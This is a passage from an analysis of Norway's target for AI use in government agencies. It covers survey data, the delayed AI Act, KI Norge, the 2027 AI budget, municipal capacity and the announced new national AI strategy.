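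The target looks even more realistic for government agencies alone. They stood at 62 or 71 per cent in the latest separate figures, depending on the survey. As a rough projection, if the figure for agencies rose by the same 12 points as the figure for the whole public sector, it reached the mid-seventies by the stricter measure and slightly above 80 by the looser one.

The main objection to crediting the government is that cheap chat tools became available and the surveys counted their use. This objection has considerable merit. In 2026, 59 per cent of public bodies used AI daily to analyse documents and write drafts, and 43 per cent used it daily for chatbots and similar assistants. Only 17 per cent used it daily in their specialist systems, for example to support decisions, and 5 per cent used it for prediction. Under the audit's rules, the growth would surely have been far smaller.

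But the arrival of the tools does not explain the timing very well. ChatGPT had been available since late 2022, yet adoption as measured in *IT i praksis* fell between 2023 and 2024. The 34-point jump came the following year, after Tung had announced the target. Private businesses had the same tools but no target, and they moved more slowly at first. Teknisk Ukeblad's *KI brukes i nesten alle hjem og i fem av ti bedrifter* gives Statistics Norway's figures for firms with at least ten employees. The share using AI grew by about 10 points a year from 2023 to 2025, then by nearly 20 points in the year to 2026, when it reached almost half.

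The target may have led public bodies to adopt AI faster. It may also have changed how they answered surveys, since a manager who knows that the minister expects 80 per cent has a reason to tick "some degree" instead of "a small degree". Results from different surveys are also hard to compare. NHO's *Bruk av kunstig intelligens i norsk næringsliv* put AI use among businesses at 55 per cent in 2025, when Statistics Norway's figure was about 30 per cent.

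### Whether to count users at all

Krogstie suspects that the government chose 80 per cent to signal that using AI is normal and not using it is the exception. If so, a low threshold was less of a flaw than it seems, because an agency has to try the technology to learn what it is good for. Several of the agencies that Rambøll and Comte Bureau visited had given staff Copilot to build up some understanding before they spent more.

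The interviews also support Reutter's other objection, that one should find the problem before choosing the solution. Agencies that handed out Copilot without suggesting uses for it found it harder to engage staff and to point to any gains. Those that began with a specific task did better. One agency had built a tool on a language model to check whether documents must go into the official records, a duty that state bodies often neglect. Such a tool may be needed by only a few employees, but they use it often.

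The share of agencies using AI does not show the differences between them, which can be large. In the lawyers' survey, 86 per cent of respondents at the Tax Administration said it had AI tools beyond off-the-shelf ones, compared with 7 per cent in the police. The share is also no longer informative once nearly all agencies count as users, as they did by 2025 under the loosest definition.

In 2026 Rambøll, which runs the main survey, wrote that the remaining work was now less about getting more organisations started with AI than about using it well and responsibly. Stokke (2026) likewise argued in an August opinion piece, *KI-politikken må handle mer om gjennomføring*, that AI policy should focus less on how many use AI and more on getting it into useful operation.

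The alternatives also have weaknesses. A target for AI in specialist systems would push small agencies to buy software they do not need, and a requirement to set goals for AI could produce little more than paperwork. Still, the government could have asked each agency to name one task that AI should improve, measure it beforehand and report the result a year later. This would have taken more work than a survey question, but it would have given the ministry some evidence on whether AI was easing the labour shortage.

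## What was delivered by December 2026

By December 2026 the government had opened KI Norge, its guidance unit for AI, and sent the Storting a bill on data. The AI Act was still not part of Norwegian law, although implementing it had seemed one of the firmest promises of 2024. Tung had left the ministry in September, and her successor, Torgeir Micaelsen, talked more about the dangers of advanced AI than about how many agencies used it.

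### The AI Act

In 2024 Tung told the auditors that a structure for enforcing the AI Act would be in place by 2026. That required the Act to enter the EEA Agreement, the Storting to pass a Norwegian AI law, and the government to decide who would supervise what. The ministry's note of 12 November 2026, reproduced in europalov.no's *KI-forordningen* (2026), shows that the Act was not yet in the EEA Agreement and the Norwegian law had no final date.

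Supervision was only partly settled. Nkom's *Internett i Norge* (2026), a yearly report from the Norwegian Communications Authority, gives Nkom itself the job of coordinating supervision and acting as the single point of contact. That broad structure goes back to a recommendation from DFØ in August 2024, which the ministry used when it consulted on a draft AI law in 2025. While writing the final bill, the ministry concluded that it had to look again at how to divide the work. In a letter of 11 May 2026, *Supplerende tildelingsbrev til DFØ 2026* (2026), it asked DFØ to recommend who should supervise three parts of the Act:

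- Article 5, which bans certain uses of AI
- Article 50, on openness, for example about when people are dealing with an AI system
- Annex III, a list of high-risk uses

DFØ has until January 2027. The annex matters a good deal to government agencies because it includes systems that help decide whether people receive public benefits.

The EU has also been slow. *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026) reports that amendments postponing some of the Act's safety requirements took effect in the EU on 27 July, and that Norway opened a consultation on them on 30 October. The ministry's consultation paper attributed the postponement to delays in technical standards, guidance and national supervision. Micaelsen said the changes would simplify the requirements and give businesses more room to test new products. Even so, Norway is well behind the EU. On 2 August, Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for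 KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026) noted that most of the Act's rules would soon apply in the EU, while Norway still had no AI law.

The delay has probably barely slowed adoption as measured by the surveys. It matters more for agencies that want to use AI in casework, because they now have to plan systems without knowing who will supervise them or when supervision will start.

### Data sharing

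In spring 2026, the government sent the Storting a bill for a new act that would bring the EU's Data Governance Act into Norwegian law. The EU regulation sets terms for reusing public-sector data that others have rights in, such as personal data and trade secrets, but it does not oblige public bodies to release anything. When Nkom described the bill in June, the government had not decided who would supervise the new law.

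In the strategy, the government had promised a data-sharing act based on NOU 2024: 14. It is unclear whether the government regards the 2026 bill as that act or as part of it. A law limited to the EU regulation would do fairly little about the auditors' complaint that agencies did not put their data in order and publish descriptions of it. Norway and the other EEA countries outside the EU were still assessing a second EU law, the Data Act, which covers data sharing between companies, among other things.

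It is also unclear whether the national prioritisation council exists yet. The employers' organisation Virke was still asking for clear priorities on data sharing in an October 2026 opinion piece, *Regjeringen må nå gå fra KI-ambisjon til handling* (Dingsør and Lystad, 2026).

### Computing power, language models and skills

Norway has made visible progress on computing power. In 2025 Sigma2 opened Olivia, a supercomputer in a former mine at Lefdal, in the west of the country, with about 300 graphics processors of the kind needed to train AI. Its main users are researchers, so it helps universities much more than it helps a directorate that wants to run a language model on confidential case files. The government's deadline for building a national AI infrastructure is 2030, so this commitment is not overdue.

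The National Library has released open Norwegian language models, which it made by training Meta's Llama models further on Norwegian text. This is much cheaper than building a model from scratch, but it leaves Norway dependent on what foreign companies choose to publish. The library also led the Mímir study, which found that training on copyrighted newspapers and non-fiction makes Norwegian models better. This finding strengthens the case for paying publishers for access and makes it more urgent to clarify the copyright rules, as the strategy promised.

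There is no clear sign that the government and KS have finished the promised strategy on skills for digital change in the public sector. The government did invite unions and employers to sign a letter of intent on responsible use of AI at work on 2 October 2026, according to Digi.no's *Regjeringen og arbeidslivet inngår KI-avtale*. In the opinion piece *KI-Norge trenger mer enn gode ambisjoner*, Sværen (2026) and two other leaders of the consultancy Accenture in Norway welcomed the agreement but wanted the government to make training a fixed part of every public-sector AI project.

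The skills shortage does not seem to have eased. Lack of skills was the barrier that most public bodies rated as large in 2026. Sværen cites an Accenture survey in which six in ten public-sector leaders found it hard to get the skills that AI requires, but the survey is global and Accenture sells such skills. Neither finding measures progress towards the strategy's own goal, which is for fewer agencies to struggle to recruit ICT specialists.

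### KI Norge

In June 2025, the ministry gave Digdir the task of setting up KI Norge. Tung launched it a year later, about six months after the deadline for the 80 per cent target. Its director is Hans Christian Holte, who used to run the welfare administration Nav. KI Norge advises businesses as well as public bodies and has a sandbox where they can try out AI systems with guidance.

At the launch, Tung said it was for organisations that want to use AI but do not know whether the law allows it, do not know where to start, or cannot afford consultants (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Slik blir KI Norge*). Public bodies had reported fairly similar barriers in the surveys.

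Advice can only partly solve problems with law and cost. Some agencies are unsure of rules that already permit what they want to do, and KI Norge can help them quickly. Others lack a legal basis for using personal data in AI, as the auditors found at Nav, and need the Storting to change the law. A small municipality may save a consultant's fee by calling KI Norge, but it still has to pay for licences and staff who can run the system.

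It is too early to judge the results. Only one in seven public bodies felt well supported by national authorities in a survey that closed in April 2026, but this was before the launch, so the survey is best read as a baseline. In October, Sommerfeldt (2026) wrote in *KI i offentlig sektor 2026* that KI Norge was still taking shape, and was especially curious whether anyone would use the sandbox.

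### The 2027 budget

On 7 October 2026 the government proposed about NOK 2.2 billion for AI and digitalisation measures in 2027, up from NOK 1.6 billion in 2026. Seglsten (2026), in *Bruker 2,2 milliarder på digitaliseringstiltak*, puts the AI part at around NOK 120 million, or roughly a twentieth. The government had already leaked the details of that part a week earlier, and Rognsvåg (2026), in *Vil bruke 120 millioner kr på KI-tiltak og ny helsechat*, lists them:

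| Measure | NOK million |
|---|---|
| Security and evaluation of AI models in KI Norge | 30 |
| A shared foundation for generative AI in the public sector | 25 |
| Introducing and using AI in the ministries | 21.3 |
| A public chatbot for health advice | 20 |
| Generative AI in the energy regulator NVE's licensing work | 20 |
| Negotiating AI contracts for the state | 5 |

This comes closer to paying for adoption than anything in the 2024 strategy. The shared foundation and the contract negotiations could especially help small agencies, which would otherwise each have to choose, secure and pay for their own tools. NVE's money is for processing licence applications faster, and the government can measure how long an application takes before and after. KI Norge gets the largest sum, but it is for security and model evaluation, not for the advice that agencies said they lacked.

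The government has budgeted for a health chatbot and wants it ready during 2027. In June 2026, however, the state company Norsk helsenett had only got as far as an AI-based search on the national health site, Helsenorge. The official in charge of the product said then that a chatbot might not be the best solution, and could not give a date for one.

The trade association TEK Norge called the AI package puny and said that NOK 120 million did not fit the government's large ambitions (Jørgenrud, 2026, *Tek Norge om statsbudsjettet*). Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg had rejected the same word a week earlier. He said the measures were targeted, and that the government wanted to spend where it expected a large effect, not to spend as much as possible.

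TEK Norge's members sell technology, so they were likely to want more spending. Still, the package is smaller than the NOK 200 million a year the government had set aside for AI research, and it is meant to serve hundreds of public organisations. Stoltenberg is right that the size of a budget shows little about its effect, but the argument would be stronger if the government had stated an expected result for each item, as it easily could have for NVE.

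Accenture's leaders objected for a different reason. They wanted the state to look at solutions that already work before spending NOK 25 million on a new one. Accenture is an interested party too, but several agencies had bought or built secure chat tools by then, so the state could end up paying for the same thing twice. That risk depends on what the "foundation" turns out to be. A joint contract and common security requirements would build on the tools agencies already have, while a new state-run chatbot would compete with them.

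### The broadband goal

The budget proposal sets aside NOK 451 million for digital infrastructure but ends the grant for building broadband. Nkom's provisional figures show that 96.3 per cent of households could get the strategy's target speed of 1 Gbit/s at the end of 2025, slightly above the baseline of 95.1 per cent.

The remaining 3.7 per cent amount to about 90,000 households. Many are presumably in places where no company expects to earn back the cost of laying fibre, and these are the homes a grant is meant for. Without the grant, the government would need a cheaper technology, another source of money, or companies willing to build at a loss. Satellite internet already covers the whole country but is usually much slower than a gigabit. The goal was within reach in 2024, but ending the grant makes it rather unlikely that Norway will meet it.

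Missing the gigabit goal would hardly affect the use of AI in government, though it would be unfair to the homes left out if they also lacked a decent slower connection. Nkom reports that 99.3 per cent of households could already get 100 Mbit/s and that the average speed people measured on fixed connections in 2026 was 173 Mbit/s, so most Norwegians evidently manage with far less than a gigabit.

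### Gains and the municipalities

The broadest criticism of the year came from the commentator Arild Haraldsen, whose *Norge trenger en ny KI-strategi* (2026) argued that the digitalisation strategy had come close to ordering the public sector to use AI, and that use was rising without anyone being able to trace the gains. The claim about an order overstates the strategy's legal force, though many managers may well have taken the target as an order. Public bodies do report gains, but these are their own estimates, and Haraldsen is referring to results for whole organisations. He cites the AI researcher Inga Strümke, who found that organisations seldom measure such gains and that the measured gains are around zero.

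Strümke's finding is limited evidence against AI. If few organisations measure their results, the available results could be unrepresentative. Early projects also have costs that later ones do not.

The outgoing minister, Tung, did not really disagree with Haraldsen. As Haraldsen notes, Tung had said AI policy must move from experiments to systematic use. Virke made a similar point about businesses, which it said had difficulty moving from pilot projects to large-scale use. It welcomed the AI package and asked for more guidance and training, and for public purchasing that encourages new solutions.

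Haraldsen called the municipalities the Achilles heel of the government's AI policy. Their finances are poor, so they are tempted to use AI to save money before they have the people to check its output. One of his cautionary examples was Tromsø, which used AI to prepare the factual basis for reorganising its nurseries and schools. He contrasted this with Oslo, whose finance commissioner, Hallstein Bjercke, had described a plan that starts from the problem to be solved, builds skills across departments and makes clear who is responsible for decisions. Haraldsen thought the plan was good but that very few municipalities could afford to follow it.

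Sommerfeldt reached much the same conclusion after reviewing talks from the 2026 edition of a yearly conference on AI in the public sector. He works for the IT consultancy Bouvet and sits on the board of GoForIT, the think tank behind the conference. He found that the most successful organisations had digital maturity, staff who understood AI, politicians willing to invest, good data platforms and some way of measuring gains. Any digital project needs these things, and many of the organisations had served the public well online before they started with AI. He concluded that those who can afford to invest in digital change will also succeed with AI.

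Conference speakers are not a representative sample, because organisations whose projects failed rarely volunteer to give talks. But the pattern fits the surveys, in which cost held back municipalities more than state bodies. If Sommerfeldt is right, progress towards a target that counts adopters will appear to improve every year while the gap between rich and poor municipalities widens. Little in the 2027 package is aimed directly at that gap. Only the shared foundation might narrow it, if municipalities can afford to use it.

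### A new minister and a new AI strategy

Haraldsen wrote in mid-September that Micaelsen's first task should be an entirely new AI strategy. Three weeks later the government announced one, due in the first half of 2027. It will replace the January 2020 strategy, which predates ChatGPT by almost three years. In *Norges KI-strategi er fra 2020. Nå skal den skrives på nytt* (Jørgenrud, 2026), Micaelsen attributes the need for a new strategy to the technology's speed and power and to new security and privacy challenges.

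Most of what Micaelsen has done since has concerned security. It was a prominent topic in an early interview with Resvoll (2026), *Digitaliseringsministeren etterspør KI som beskytter mot KI*. On 6 November Micaelsen announced that the safety of the most advanced AI models would be Norway's main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digitalisation in 2027. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) links this to a call for human control of such models that Prime Minister Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched in September.

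A week later, the ministry announced a fast-working expert group on what AI means for Norway's fundamental security interests, in *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser* (2026). Its leader is Olav Lysne, a professor at OsloMet and director of the research centre SimulaMet, who previously led government commissions on digital vulnerability and on national control of infrastructure. The group has eight members and must deliver its recommendations by 1 March 2027, according to *Norway Weighs AI Threats* (Teige, 2026). The ministry told Jørgenrud (2026), in *Lysne får hasteoppdrag om KI-trusler*, that it would use the advice in both the AI strategy and a revised national security strategy.

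The new emphasis also matters for adoption, which has grown largely because public bodies bought tools from a few foreign companies. At the meeting in Copenhagen on 6 November, the Nordic and Baltic ministers declared that the region had become too reliant on a small number of providers of critical digital services. Virke wants a national strategy for digital sovereignty, with open standards in public contracts so that customers can change supplier. Accenture's leaders consider independence from American technology unrealistic, and say that on average only 36 per cent of AI projects and datasets need a "sovereign" solution. They still want the new strategy to include goals for whether critical services can keep running if a supplier drops out. This becomes more important as the government's adoption policy succeeds, because an agency that has rebuilt its casework around a single model cannot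 go back to its old methods as easily as one that only uses a chatbot to draft letters.

The target that all government agencies shall use AI by 2030 still stands, at least formally. It belongs to the digitalisation strategy, which runs until 2030, and the coming AI strategy replaces a different document. Micaelsen does not seem to have repeated or dropped the target. The government also plans separate national statistics on AI, which would be a good opportunity to define what counts as AI use by an agency.
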